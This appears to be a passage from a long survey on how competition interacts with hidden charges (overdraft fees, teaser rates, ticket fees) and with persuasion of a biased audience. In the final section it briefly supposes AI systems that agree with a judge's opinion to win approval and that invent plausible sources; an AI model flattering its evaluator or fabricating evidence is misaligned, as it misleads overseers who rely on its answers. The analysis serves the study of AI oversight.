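In the earlier example of three equal firms selling only the $12 product, silence fails and nobody makes a profit. Now one firm invents a further charge of $1.50 that buyers will overlook. If only the inventor can use it, its rivals would still earn just $1.67 per buyer from deception, so they would reveal the prices. If the rivals copy the charge, each firm earns about $2.17 per buyer, and all three prefer silence. The charge itself accounts for only 50 cents of the inventor's $2.17, but the inventor gains the full amount because deception would fail without the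 charge.

A useful invention can have the opposite effect. Suppose one of these firms, while profiting from deception, finds an improvement that would add $1 to the product's value. Because its rivals could copy the improvement at once, the firm could not raise its price or win customers from them. But an honest firm could now earn up to $3 per buyer, so one of the three would reveal the deception and all of them would lose their profits. The firm would therefore pay to keep the improvement off the market.

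Improvements that rivals cannot copy are more profitable, especially if the product is wasteful. If one of three firms raises the value of its product from $9 to $9.50, it can charge fifty cents more upfront and still win every naive buyer. With the original $6 hidden price, its profit rises from $1.67 to $5.50 per buyer in the market. Its rivals could respond by revealing the hidden prices if the product were worth more than it cost, but none of them could sell a wasteful product honestly.

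American credit card issuers don't seem to mind being copied. Many supply account data to a service called Argus, which tells them about one another's practices, including how they charge fees. This fits the model, though issuers could have other reasons for sharing data.

### Low headline prices and low quality

When the headline price has no floor and every buyer must pay the hidden charge, competition can protect buyers by lowering the headline price, as in the hotel example. Inderst and Obradovits (2016), in *Excessive Competition for Headline Prices*, show how this protection can fail. They assume that some buyers compare offers and choose the one with the most quality per dollar of headline price, while others see only one firm's offer and accept it if it seems worth the price.

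Suppose a good product is worth $100 and costs $70 to make, while a poor one is worth $50 and costs $40. The good product creates $30 of value beyond its cost, and the poor one creates $10. The table shows what happens when competition lowers headline prices until each seller breaks even, counting the hidden charge.

| Hidden charge | Good product's headline price | Quality per dollar | Poor product's headline price | Quality per dollar |
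|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $70 | 1.43 | $40 | 1.25 |
| $10 | $60 | 1.67 | $30 | 1.67 |
| $30 | $40 | 2.50 | $10 | 5.00 |

The good product always costs $30 more, but as headline prices fall, that $30 looks larger. Once the hidden charge exceeds $10, the poor product looks like the better deal. If buyers compared the prices by subtraction, the hidden charge would not affect their choice.

In the full model, firms charge more than this because some buyers see only one offer, but hidden charges still shift sales towards the poor product. Hidden charges also affect which product firms make. With these figures, both firms make the good product as long as the hidden charge is below about $23 if 60% of buyers compare offers, or below $15 if 80% do. More comparison shopping makes the problem worse because firms gain more from looking cheap.

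However, comparison shopping also gives the maker of the good product more reason to reveal hidden charges. Revealing them raises headline prices and makes the $30 difference look smaller again, although the firm loses its own hidden revenue. When 60% of buyers compare, revealing the charges is worthwhile if they are no more than $30. If they are between $23 and $30, a firm that switched to the poor product would prompt its rival to reveal them, so neither firm switches and the charges stay hidden. Above $30, revealing them is no longer worthwhile for the rival, so the threat doesn't prevent switching. Inderst and Obradovits therefore argue that competition works best alongside rules that limit hidden charges.

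This complicates the inference about mutual funds. In a market like this one, firms can stay silent while selling good products, because the threat of disclosure stops either firm from selling a poor one.

### Revealing charges before setting prices

Gabaix and Laibson assume that firms set prices and decide whether to reveal add-on charges at the same time. In *Unshrouding for Competitive Advantage*, firms decide whether to reveal the charges first, so doing so can influence the prices rivals set afterwards. If disclosure is free and firms earn different amounts from add-ons, at least one firm reveals the charges in almost every case.

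Suppose one hotel earns $20 per guest from extras and its rival earns $5. The first hotel can afford to cut its room rate further than its rival can to attract guests. If the rival warns travellers about extras before either hotel sets its rate, the first hotel expects to earn less from each guest and has less reason to cut its rate, so the rival gains from weaker price competition.

The paper's real-world example is the bank Barclays, which earned little from actively managed funds because it lacked scale. When it launched its index-tracking iShares funds, it ran advertising that criticised the hidden costs and poor performance of active funds, which it continued to sell. Firms have no such motive to expose hidden costs if they all earn the same from add-ons, and the motive may be too weak to justify an expensive campaign.

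### How the number of sellers matters in other settings

In Gabaix and Laibson's model, the number of firms does not affect whether prices stay hidden. Wenzel (2014), in *Consumer Myopia, Competition and the Incentives to Unshroud Add-on Information*, changes one assumption, so that more naive buyers learn about the add-on when more firms advertise it. Suppose each hotel's message reaches 30% of the guests who are still naive. Messages from two hotels leave 49% of them naive, which is below the 50% threshold in the earlier example, so a third hotel has no reason to return to hidden charges. Open pricing can therefore last even if every guest was naive at the start, though hidden pricing also remains possible. But if advertising is expensive, adding firms beyond some point makes open pricing harder to sustain, because each firm earns less money to spend on advertising.

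The laboratory experiment in which two sellers often hid charges and four did not supports the shrouding condition less than it may appear to. Sellers in *Shrouding add-on information* faced a price floor, but revealing the charge did not win them extra customers. Four sellers probably hid it less often because any one of them could reveal it, which made it harder to coordinate on hiding it. When the same two sellers met repeatedly, the option to hide charges also helped them keep their main prices high, because each could punish a price cut by revealing the charges in later rounds. Dahremöller (2013), in *Strategic Product Placement and Pricing in Markets with Inattentive Consumers*, argues that the absence of any firm educating buyers can even be a sign of a cartel.

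Having more sellers did not reliably help buyers who had to discover the charges themselves. *Obfuscation in Competitive Markets* (Fehr and Wu, 2025) reports on experimental markets with six sellers over 20 rounds. Buyers saw a headline price but had to spend time, which cost them money, to learn the value and price of each add-on. In a comparison group where buyers could see each product's overall value at once, prices fell to cost within a few rounds.

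When the add-ons made the product more valuable, sellers kept about a third of the total gains from trade, even in the later rounds. They tended to list the worst add-ons last, where buyers were least likely to look. When the add-ons only split the price into more parts, half the markets moved towards simple products, and buyers in those markets got nearly all the gains. In the other half, products stayed complicated and sellers did about as well as they had with useful add-ons.

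Overpricing was therefore most consistent when the add-ons were useful, whereas Heidhues and colleagues expect deception to be most consistent when the product is bad. In their model, one honest firm can inform all buyers at once. Buyers in the experiment learned from their own search, and they grew wary of complicated products only when the extra features usually made the deal worse.

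## Evidence from overdraft fees, teaser rates and other hidden charges

Banks, card issuers and ticket sellers have kept charges hidden for years despite facing competition, so competition does not reliably remove hidden charges. It is harder to establish whether competition causes them. A study would have to compare similar markets with more and less competition, or follow one market as competition changed. Most field studies instead test the models' assumptions about buyers, such as whether they overlook a charge and how they respond when a seller mentions it.

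Much of the evidence comes from bank overdrafts. Banks often advertise accounts as free, but when customers spend more than their account holds, the bank can cover the payment and charge them a fee or interest. *Unshrouding*, by Alan, Cemalcılar and colleagues, reports that government auditors have found that banks rarely market overdrafts to new customers and sometimes discourage staff from explaining the terms.

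### What happened when a bank mentioned its overdraft charges

If customers underestimate what an overdraft costs, a bank may lose business by mentioning the cost, even to advertise a discount. Alan and colleagues tested this with Yapı Kredi, one of Turkey's largest banks, which charged 60% a year on overdrafts, well above typical credit card rates. Customers who checked their accounts saw how much they could withdraw, including the overdraft limit. To find the interest rate, they had to go through several screens or contact the bank.

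From September to December 2012, the bank sent text messages to 108,000 customers who could overdraw but had not done so in the three months before selection. A random half received an offer of 50% off their overdraft interest, either alone or combined with a discount for using a debit card or for paying bills automatically. A sixth received a reminder that they had an overdraft, with its limit but not its price. The remaining third received only the debit card or bill payment discount.

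About 31% of the customers overdrew during the experiment. The table shows how the messages changed that share.

| Message | Compared with | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Overdraft reminder without a price | Messages that do not mention overdrafts | +0.9 |
| Half-price overdraft, all versions | Reminder without a price | −1.2 |
| Half-price overdraft alone | Reminder without a price | −0.7 |
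| Half-price overdraft and bill payment discount | Reminder without a price | −1.4 |
| Half-price overdraft and debit card discount | Reminder without a price | −1.7 |

If customers had already known the price, they should have overdrawn more when the bank halved it. They did not, which suggests that the offer made them think about a cost they had been ignoring. The result for the half-price offer alone could be due to chance. The combined offers had a clearer effect, perhaps because they reminded customers of the payments that lead to overdrafts.

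The effects are small. By subtraction, customers who received a half-price offer overdrew only about 0.3 points less often than customers whose messages did not mention overdrafts. Most of the 1.2-point gap therefore comes from the reminder increasing overdrafts. The experiment is better evidence that a 50% price cut brought in no extra business than that it drove business away.

General distrust of the bank's offers would not explain this, since the bill payment discount raised sign-ups by 0.4 points, as the bank intended. Alan and colleagues also cite studies in Brazil and Mexico in which messages about the interest rate on expensive credit cards had little effect. Borrowers may already think about the main price of a loan but not about the price of an add-on.

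A single message had no detectable effect, and the effects of repeated messages disappeared about two months after the last one. Anyone who wanted to educate these customers would have to keep paying for reminders, and banks could respond with advertisements that mention the overdraft but not its price. Alan and colleagues therefore expect that a regulator or an honest firm would lose an advertising contest with established banks.

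Yapı Kredi would not send a message that stated the 60% rate, or one that mentioned the cost of overdrafts without offering a discount, so the experiment did not test blunter warnings, which might have had a larger effect. Alan and colleagues conclude that a bank would not gain market share by competing on overdraft prices, but the experiment included no rival bank and only existing Yapı Kredi customers, not people choosing where to open an account.

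The Turkish market may not have been very competitive either. Five banks held more than half of it, and in 2013 the competition authority fined 12 banks for fixing the prices of loans, including overdrafts. The experiment supports the models' assumption that customers underestimate the charge, but it is weaker evidence on whether competing banks would have kept the price hidden without an agreement.

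In *Limited and Varying Consumer Attention*, Stango and Zinman (2014) found longer-lasting effects in the United States. They studied members of a market research panel who answered surveys on various topics. People whose surveys included questions about overdrafts were less likely to pay an overdraft fee that month, and those who took several such surveys overdrew less for up to two years. Respondents avoided fees by making fewer debit payments when their balances were low and by cancelling automatic withdrawals. The effects were also significant among people with less education and financial knowledge.

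These customers could avoid the charge without changing banks once they were reminded of it. A rival bank that paid for such reminders would therefore face the curse of debiasing.

### American overdraft fees since 2019

American banks usually charge a flat fee, often about $35, for each overdraft. Many also used to charge a nonsufficient funds (NSF) fee when they refused a payment. From 2015 to 2019, banks with more than $1 billion in assets collected between $11 billion and $12 billion a year in overdraft and NSF fees, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) report *Overdraft/NSF Revenue in 2023 down more than 50% versus pre-pandemic levels* (2024). An earlier CFPB report, *Overdraft/NSF Fee Reliance Since 2015*, described individual banks' reliance on the fees before the pandemic as remarkably persistent.

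Revenue then fell from $11.96 billion in 2019 to $7.61 billion in 2022 and $5.83 billion in 2023. Pandemic relief payments, which raised account balances, probably caused most of the fall in 2020 and 2021. Revenue began to recover in late 2021 but fell again as banks changed their policies. The table shows what happened at five banks, with revenue in millions of dollars.

| Bank | 2019 | 2023 | Main changes |
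|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 2,061 | 1,104 | No NSF fee; no charge for small overdrafts or those repaid by the next day |
| Wells Fargo | 1,696 | 937 | No NSF fee; no charge for overdrafts repaid by the next day |
| Bank of America | 1,563 | 140 | No NSF fee; overdraft fee cut to $10 |
| Capital One | 154 | 1 | Both fees abolished |
| Citibank | 109 | 2 | Both fees abolished |

Capital One and Citibank had much less to lose than the three banks above them. So did Ally, an online bank that abolished its overdraft fee in 2021. The National Consumer Law Center (2021), an advocacy group, noted that Ally had never earned a significant amount from the fee. These cases fit the finding in *Unshrouding for Competitive Advantage* that a firm earning less than its rivals from add-ons may gain by drawing attention to them. Bank of America fits less well, because it gave up more than $1.4 billion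 a year.

Some firms also advertised that they didn't charge overdraft fees. In Money's *Will Overdraft Fees Increase Under Trump?*, a Capital One spokesperson called free overdrafts a "centerpiece" of the bank's mission. Dave, a financial technology company, offered an account with no overdraft fees that alerted customers as they spent. Customers could respond to these offers without understanding how other banks priced their accounts, because "no overdraft fees" is easy to compare with a $35 fee.

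In Gabaix and Laibson's basic model, a bank that lost overdraft revenue would have to raise the price of its accounts. But in the CFPB's figures, revenue from account maintenance and cash machine fees rose only from $5.99 billion in 2019 to $6.04 billion in 2023, although it rose by 23% at JPMorgan and 40% at PNC. Banks might have recovered money in ways these figures do not cover, such as by paying less interest on deposits. Still, such a small overall increase fits a market with a price floor, where hidden charges had left banks a profit on each customer.

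Estimates of profit per customer show a similar pattern. The consulting firm Oliver Wyman estimated that a bank earned more than $700 a year on a basic account held by a heavy user of overdrafts, and $57 on one held by a customer who never used them. Banks apparently made some money even on customers who avoided the fee, whereas the hotel in the example lost money on guests who avoided the add-ons.

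The people who pay the most may not be naive. The CFPB found that the fewer than 9% of account holders who overdrew more than ten times a year paid nearly 80% of the fees. They had many chances to learn about the charge, and some may have had no cheaper way to borrow. *Surveying The Changing Overdraft Fee Landscape* (Kurzendoerfer, 2025) cites a CFPB survey in which 43% of people who had paid an overdraft fee in the past year said the latest one surprised them. So some people don't expect the fee, but others pay it knowingly, and telling those people about it would not help them much.

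### Competition or regulatory pressure

Banks made most of these cuts without a new law. In *Is the Era of Overdraft Fees Over?* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2023), Neely wrote that competition "arguably has affected overdraft practices more than anything else." Online banking had given customers more choices, and some were leaving banks that charged the fees. Curinos' *Competition Drives Overdraft Overhaul* also credits new technology and a focus on customers' financial health more than regulation. Curinos is a consultancy that works with banks, so it has some interest in this explanation.

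There are good reasons to doubt that competition caused most of the fall in overdraft fees. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Large Banks Improve Overdraft Policies and Cut Fees* (2022) describes an April 2022 letter in which Pew told the CFPB that overdraft and NSF fees had shown no signs of price competition and did not follow banks' costs. Klein pointed out in Brookings' *Getting Over Overdraft* that the new firms offering accounts without the fees were tiny compared with the banking system. Banks had also competed for customers throughout the decades when the fees grew.

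Regulators were also becoming more active. In June 2022 the CFPB said it was examining overdraft practices at more than 20 banks, and the next month New York's regulator urged banks in the state to limit the fees (S&P Global, *Banks change overdraft policies amid competition, regulatory pressure*, 2022). The CFPB also got financial institutions to agree to refund more than $240 million in unfair fees.

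However, *Why Have Overdraft Fees Declined* (2023), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, observes that the threat of new rules alone seems unlikely to have persuaded banks to give up billions of dollars. The post suggests that both explanations may be right. Regulators' warnings may have led a few banks to change their policies, and other banks then had to follow to keep their customers.

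The timing does little to settle the question, because even the banks that moved first made their decisions while regulators were paying close attention to overdrafts. The National Consumer Law Center published its response to Capital One's decision on December 1, 2021, the same day the CFPB released its report on banks' reliance on overdraft fees.

Events since 2025 provide a rough test, because much of the regulatory pressure disappeared. In December 2024, the CFPB issued an overdraft rule for banks with more than $10 billion in assets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress Repeals CFPB’s Overdraft Rule*, banks would have had to cap their fees at $5, cap them at cost, or treat overdrafts like other loans and disclose the terms. The rule was due to take effect in October 2025, but Congress cancelled it with *Public Law 119-10* (2025), which the president signed on May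 9. The CFPB also withdrew guidance that had warned banks about surprise fees.

An analyst at Fitch Ratings predicted in Bank Director's *Why Regulatory Relief Is Unlikely to Revive Deposit Fee Income* that competition and technology would keep pushing overdraft fees down, but revenue from them has risen. *US bank overdraft fees jump 9% to four-year high, data shows* (Gandel and Gillison, 2026) reports that banks collected $1.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 23% more than in the second quarter of 2025. Between the first quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, overdraft revenue rose by 32% at JPMorgan and by 200% at First-Citizens, a large regional bank.

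At least one bank has partly reversed an earlier cut to its overdraft fee. BMO had reduced the fee from $36 to $15, but in 2026 it raised the fee to $20 and began charging for overdrafts of more than $20 instead of more than $50, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Overdraft Fees Rising In Absence of CFPB Rule* (2026).

Weaker regulation may not explain the whole increase. Real wages in America have fallen since April 2026, and households under strain overdraw more often. Some of the growth began earlier. USAA, a bank for military families, introduced overdraft fees in late 2023, when the CFPB was still pressing banks to cut them, and total revenue at reporting banks rose to $6.1 billion in 2024. The cap never took effect, so its repeal did not change what any bank could legally charge.

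Most of the earlier reduction has lasted. Quarterly revenue is still little more than half its 2019 average, and Capital One, Citibank and Ally still charge no overdraft fees. Competition could explain this, but so could banks' expectation of future regulation. The president of Moebs Services, which advises banks on fees, told Gandel and Gillison that most banks did not want to introduce fees they would later have to reverse.

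Most likely, pressure from regulators started or accelerated many of the cuts, and competition helped spread and preserve them. No study has measured the two contributions separately. But the fees lasted for decades despite competition, and some large banks can still collect them while rivals openly offer free overdrafts. JPMorgan and Wells Fargo together collected $590 million in the third quarter of 2026, about as much as the rest of the 20 largest banks combined.

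### Who gained from the cuts

*Bank Fees and Household Financial Well-Being* (Pagel, Sridhar and Williams, 2026) uses individual transactions to study changes that large banks made to their fee policies between 2017 and 2022. When banks abolished NSF fees, customers at every income level paid less. When banks relaxed their overdraft policies, only customers with higher incomes or more cash in their accounts paid less in overdraft fees. Those customers later paid less in late fees and interest as well.

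Overdraft fees fell by about 4.9% on average, according to Money. This is far smaller than the fall in banks' total revenue, but the two figures measure different things. Pagel and colleagues estimated the effect of particular policy changes on customers in their data, while the CFPB compared all reported revenue in 2019 and 2023, including NSF fees that banks had abolished.

A grace period helps customers who can put money into the account by the next day, and a minimum charge threshold helps those who overdraw by small amounts. Neither helps much when someone is short of money for a week. Financial Health Network's *Overdraft Trends Amid Historic Policy Shifts* found that 17% of households with checking accounts reported paying an overdraft or NSF fee in 2022, about the same share as in the previous two years.

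Total revenue is also higher than the banks report. The CFPB's totals exclude small banks and credit unions (nonprofit lenders owned by their members). The National Consumer Law Center estimates that, with these lenders included, Americans paid $12.4 billion in overdraft and NSF fees in 2025. That estimate assumes that revenue grew as fast across the whole industry as at the 20 largest consumer banks.

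### What fee caps have done

The $5 cap never took effect, so nobody can measure its effects. The CFPB had expected it to save households $5 billion a year, or $225 for each household that pays the fees. An earlier policy change gives some idea of the likely costs and benefits. *Hold the Check*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, reports that when national banks became exempt from state limits on fees, they raised their fees by about $2.50 relative to other banks. But the share of national banks willing to cover overdrafts also rose, by about 17% relative to the comparison group.

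A cap can therefore make overdrafts cheaper while leaving some customers unable to get them. Whether this hurts those customers depends on their alternatives. A customer may be better off if the bank refuses a coffee purchase that would have triggered a $35 fee, but may not be if the bank bounces their rent cheque.

In May 2013, Turkey capped the interest that banks charged for overdrafts. When the authorities announced the cap, Turkish bank shares fell by 1.4%, and shares in the bank most reliant on overdrafts fell by 2.1%. Investors evidently did not expect the banks to recover all the lost revenue by raising other prices. In the models, firms without a price floor would recover all of it.

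The CARD Act, a 2009 American credit card law, provides much more direct evidence. It restricted late fees and required card issuers to get customers' consent before charging them for exceeding their credit limit. *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet, Mahoney and Stroebel, 2015) compared consumer cards with small business cards, which the law did not cover, using data that included 160 million accounts.

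The fee limits cut the cost of borrowing on consumer cards by 1.6% of average balances a year, and by more than 5.3% for the borrowers with the lowest credit scores. The researchers found no offsetting increase in interest charges and no reduction in lending, and they estimated the total saving at $11.9 billion a year. Competition had not been returning all the fee revenue to borrowers through lower interest rates. If it had, limiting the fees should have pushed those rates up.

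The law also required monthly statements to show how much a customer would save by paying off the balance over three years. This disclosure helped borrowers far less than the limits on what issuers could charge, increasing the share of account holders making the suggested payment by only half a percentage point.

### Card offers and mortgages with teaser rates

A teaser rate is a low introductory rate that attracts borrowers and later rises. Ru and Schoar (2020), in *Do Credit Card Companies Screen for Behavioral Biases?*, studied more than 1.3 million credit card offers to American consumers. They recorded each offer's terms, where the terms appeared, the size of the type and the complexity of the language. Issuers tended to obscure late fees, over-limit fees and the higher interest rates that followed a missed payment. Issuers were also more likely to send less-educated consumers offers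 that relied on these later charges and hid them more heavily.

In an earlier version of the paper, Ru and Schoar reported that cards with low introductory rates had later charges that rose more steeply than those on other cards offered to the same type of borrower. Cards that earned air miles, which issuers offered mainly to the most-educated consumers, relied much less on such charges.

Card issuers can send different offers to different households, so having many sophisticated customers does little to protect naive ones, as in Kosfeld and Schüwer's case of firms that can tell buyers apart. Education only imperfectly predicts who will overlook a fee, but issuers can still use it to direct the worst terms towards people who are more likely to accept them.

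Issuers also limit their reliance on hidden later charges, because customers who cannot repay their debt are unlikely to pay late fees. Ru and Schoar found that issuers relied more on these charges after states increased unemployment insurance, which made customers less likely to run out of money and default.

The offers show what issuers try to sell to whom, but not how much each household later pays. They are good evidence that competing firms target buyers' mistakes. But because they all come from a market where issuers compete for customers, they do not show whether the same firms would behave better or worse with fewer rivals.

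Many British mortgages have a low fixed teaser rate for the first few years and then move to a higher variable rate unless the borrower refinances. *Refinancing Cross-Subsidies in the Mortgage Market*, by Fisher, Gavazza and colleagues, used administrative data on British mortgages to estimate what borrowers would pay if lenders charged everyone a single rate. It found that borrowers who refinanced promptly benefited from the existing system at the expense of those who stayed on the higher rate. On average, poorer households and areas subsidised richer ones.

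This is close to the transfer Gabaix and Laibson describe, with refinancing as the effort sophisticated buyers make to avoid the add-on. A lender that reminded its rivals' customers to refinance might win some of them, but it could offer them only another mortgage with a low initial rate, which they would later have to refinance again. It also would not want its own customers to learn to refinance. The estimate depends on a model of how borrowers and lenders would respond to a single rate, a response nobody has observed.

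### Headline rates on complex investments

Investment products offer a way to study the headline rate itself. Banks design structured products for households, with returns that depend on a formula. For example, a product might pay 8% a year as long as a group of shares does not fall below a certain level. *Catering to investors through product complexity* (Célérier and Vallée, 2016) analysed the formulas of 55,000 such products that European banks sold between 2002 and 2010 and measured how complex each one was.

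The structured products became more complex over the period, and risky ones became more common. More complex products advertised higher headline rates. As ordinary interest rates fell, the headline rates did not fall with them, so the gap widened between what a savings account paid and what a structured product appeared to pay. Investors could earn the headline rate only if the conditions in the product's formula held.

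In a 2015 version of the study, Célérier and Vallée reported that products with high headline rates and complex formulas were more profitable for banks, performed worse for investors and more often exposed investors to a complete loss. Banks were more likely to issue these products when interest rates were low, which is when a high headline rate would most tempt investors used to higher returns.

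These findings support one part of Inderst and Obradovits's argument, that firms may compete on an attractive headline while offering a worse product. A bank that accurately advertised a safe product's modest return would look unattractive beside a rival's 8%. But the study links the products to changes in interest rates, not in the number of banks. A bank without competitors might also use a high headline rate to persuade savers to move money from ordinary deposits.

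To show that competition was responsible, researchers would need to find that banks increased headline rates and complexity when a rival entered their market, by more than falling interest rates would predict. The higher profits show that competition did not pass all the gains from complexity back to investors, whereas it would in the hotel example, but they do not show that more competition would make the products worse.

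### Ticket fees and the American disclosure rule

In early 2014 StubHub, an American ticket resale site, began showing buyers prices that included its fees, a practice it later dropped. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary, Sweeney and Tadelis, 2021) describes an experiment the site ran in 2015. Some visitors still saw the full price from the start, while others first saw a lower price and learned about the fees only at checkout.

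Visitors who learned about the fees late spent about 21% more and were about 14% more likely to complete a purchase. They also chose better and more expensive seats. The effects extended to experienced users, who had presumably seen ticket fees before. After the experiment, StubHub returned to showing the fees at the end.

Competition gave StubHub one reason to hide its fees, because its tickets looked more expensive than those on sites that left their fees out. But the experiment compared visitors who had already come to StubHub, and hiding the fees increased their spending, so a site with no competitors would also have had a reason to hide them. The case therefore shows that competition failed to reward a seller that showed its fees upfront, but not that competition alone made the seller hide them.

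The experiment also does not show whether buyers who left after seeing the full price bought tickets elsewhere or not at all. If they went to a site that added the same fees at checkout, StubHub lost the sale and the buyers gained nothing from seeing the full price early. A law requiring every seller to show the full price upfront removes this problem, since no site can then look cheaper by showing its fees later.

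Since May 2025, a Federal Trade Commission rule has imposed such a requirement on sellers of live-event tickets and short-term lodging, including hotels. Any price they advertise must include all mandatory charges that they can calculate in advance. The rule does not limit the size of the fees, but it lets buyers compare full prices before choosing a seller. It does not cover optional extras such as hotel parking, the kind of charge in Gabaix and Laibson's example.

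## Competition to persuade a biased audience

A bank customer who learns of a $35 overdraft fee understands the problem at once. Judging AI systems' arguments is harder, because a judge who misreads arguments may also misread the one that would correct the mistake. Economists have a separate group of models for this situation, in which rivals compete to influence what an audience believes.

People have long hoped that such competition informs the audience. Gentzkow and Kamenica, in *Competition in persuasion*, find this hope in First Amendment law, media ownership rules and courts where two sides argue before a judge. Some models of competition support it, but others predict that rivals will cater to the audience's errors.

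### When rivals bring out the facts

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied parties who try to influence a decision by presenting verifiable information, which they can withhold but not invent. A decision-maker who knows what each party wants and what it might be hiding may not need competition. That person treats silence as a bad sign, as the sophisticated hotel guests did when a hotel hid its add-on price.

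Competition matters more when the decision-maker is naive. Suppose a court has to set compensation for a fire that did $50,000 of damage. The owner wants the highest possible award and the insurer the lowest. If the court is about to award $70,000 because it has not seen an old receipt, the insurer will produce the receipt. If it is about to award $30,000, the owner will produce evidence that the loss was larger. Any wrong award hurts one side, which gives that side a reason to supply the missing fact. The court can therefore reach the right award even if it takes every document at face value and never considers what either side is withholding.

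This works only if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough to inform an unsophisticated audience, and rivals who all gain from the same omission have no reason to correct it. In *Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers*, Ispano and Schwardmann (2016) also found that competition does not always protect buyers who read too little into a seller's silence, and that information campaigns and compulsory disclosure sometimes harm them.

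Lying must also be hard for the parties. Vaccari (2023) notes that people can often misreport information without undue difficulty, and an AI system can invent a plausible source with almost no effort. Finally, the court has to understand the receipt, because the parties' opposed interests can make up for the court's lack of suspicion but not for wrong conclusions it draws from the evidence.

Another line of research, called Bayesian persuasion, assumes an audience that revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to update a probability. A persuader chooses what kind of evidence to gather, and the audience sees both how the persuader gathered it and what it showed. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a single persuader can still take advantage of such an audience.

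Suppose 200 out of 300 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts whenever guilt is more likely than innocence. Without any evidence, the judge would convict everyone. A defence lawyer commissions a forensic test that clears all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones. Anyone the test clears is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the judge acquits when the odds are even, so all 200 cleared defendants are acquitted. The judge understands the test perfectly but decides only 200 of the 300 cases correctly, which is no better than convicting everyone.

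A prosecutor who knows about this test has a reason to commission a better one, which would identify the 100 guilty people among those the first test cleared. The judge would then decide every case correctly. But a prosecutor who plans as if there were no defence lawyer would offer no evidence, because the judge convicts everyone by default. Collina and colleagues use this case to show that advisers need to take each other into account as well as have different aims.

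Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, found that competition can leave such an audience either better or worse informed. They also found a condition under which competing persuaders always reveal at least as much as colluding ones, whatever their goals. Roughly, each persuader must be able to add any missing information without help from the others. In a companion paper, *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016), they let persuaders choose any kind of evidence, including evidence that depends on what their rivals find, and found that more competition tended to reveal more information.

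Having more persuaders can also help. In a model from Au and Kawai's *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), several persuaders each promote their own proposal, and each reveals more as the number of persuaders grows. In a laboratory experiment from Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion* (2021), two competing persuaders revealed more in total than a single one did.

But a second adviser can leave even a perfectly rational audience worse off. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show this in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* for advisers who have to pay to disclose what they know, because each may disclose less when another is present.

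### Newspapers that agree with their readers

In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) assume that readers like to see their beliefs confirmed and that newspapers can slant stories to please them. Newspapers can do this without printing anything false. Harvard Magazine's *The Market for News* describes an example in which unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%. One newspaper runs the headline "Recession fears grow" above a photograph of people queuing for benefits in Detroit. Another announces a "Turnaround in sight", says the rate "inched up" and quotes a strategist who thinks a weak labour market will be good for profits.

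If all readers expect a recession and prefer news that confirms it, a newspaper that reports economic figures neutrally will lose readers to a gloomier rival unless it becomes gloomy too or cuts its price. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, competition makes the papers cheaper, but they all slant towards the readers' shared belief. Pointing out a rival's slant would be a poor way to attract readers, since the slant is part of what they are paying for.

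When readers disagree, newspapers divide the market and slant towards extreme positions. Someone who read all of them could still get an unbiased picture. Mullainathan and Shleifer therefore conclude that the variety of readers' beliefs matters more for accuracy than competition.

*Another view of news bias as selling point* quotes an interview in which Mullainathan said that discussion of media bias had grown along with competition over the previous 20 years. This is weak support for the model, because discussion of bias can grow even if bias does not. But the model's reasoning applies directly to AI systems that compete for one judge's approval, because a single judge is like a readership with one shared set of beliefs. If the judge gives higher scores to answers that agree with its opinion, every competing system has the same reason to agree.

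### Interpretations that fit the facts too well

An audience can also go wrong when it only wants to find the best explanation. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) assume that everyone already has the same facts and that persuaders compete to interpret them. The audience adopts whichever interpretation makes the facts most likely, given its prior beliefs. This rule favours persuaders who can choose their story after seeing the facts.

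In one of their examples, an investor is considering an actively managed fund that had high returns last year. He believes that 20% of such funds are good, and he will invest only if he becomes at least 50% confident that this one is. He also believes that 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones have high returns in a given year. The chance of a high return is therefore

0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 25% = 35%.

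Good funds account for 15 of those 35 percentage points, so after seeing the high return he is 43% confident and does not invest.

A broker who wants the investor to buy into the fund could claim that only good funds have high returns. But high returns would then have had only a 20% chance, so the investor would find his own interpretation more convincing. The broker does better by admitting that 18.75% of bad funds have high returns too. This explains last year's result as well as the investor's own interpretation does, which is enough to persuade him in the model, and it raises his confidence that the fund is good to 57%.

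Schwartzstein and Sunderam's example has only one broker, but their results for competing persuaders show what happens when a rival wants the investor not to invest. The rival might argue that reckless funds are the most likely to have a spectacular year. The table compares the interpretations.

| Interpretation | Good funds with high returns | Bad funds with high returns | Chance of last year's result | Confidence that the fund is good |
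|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor's own view | 75% | 25% | 35% | 43% |
| Broker's first claim | 100% | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Broker's better claim | 100% | 18.75% | 35% | 57% |
| Rival's claim | 44% | 100% | 89% | 10% |
| Every fund was bound to do well | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% |

The rival's claim beats the broker's because it makes last year's result much less surprising. The broker could respond with a more modest claim that fits even better, such as one that leaves the investor 21% confident. The contest can end only when the investor is back at his initial 20%, because an interpretation that makes the high returns inevitable explains them perfectly but also implies that he can learn nothing about the fund from them.

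This follows from the paper's general rule that an interpretation's best possible fit is one divided by the largest factor by which it raises the probability of any possibility. The broker's better claim raises the probability that the fund is good from 20% to 57%, a factor of about 2.86, so it can give last year's result a probability of at most 35%. An interpretation that moves the audience away from its starting belief therefore leaves room for an opponent to offer one that fits better.

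If the investor's own view was correct, competition protected him from a bad decision, but it also left his confidence further from the correct 43% than the broker alone had. If instead 90% of good funds and only 10% of bad ones have high returns, the investor should be 69% confident, and competition led him to reject a good investment. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that when persuaders want to move the audience in opposite directions, and the audience will consider any interpretation, competition cancels out sound evidence along with misleading evidence.

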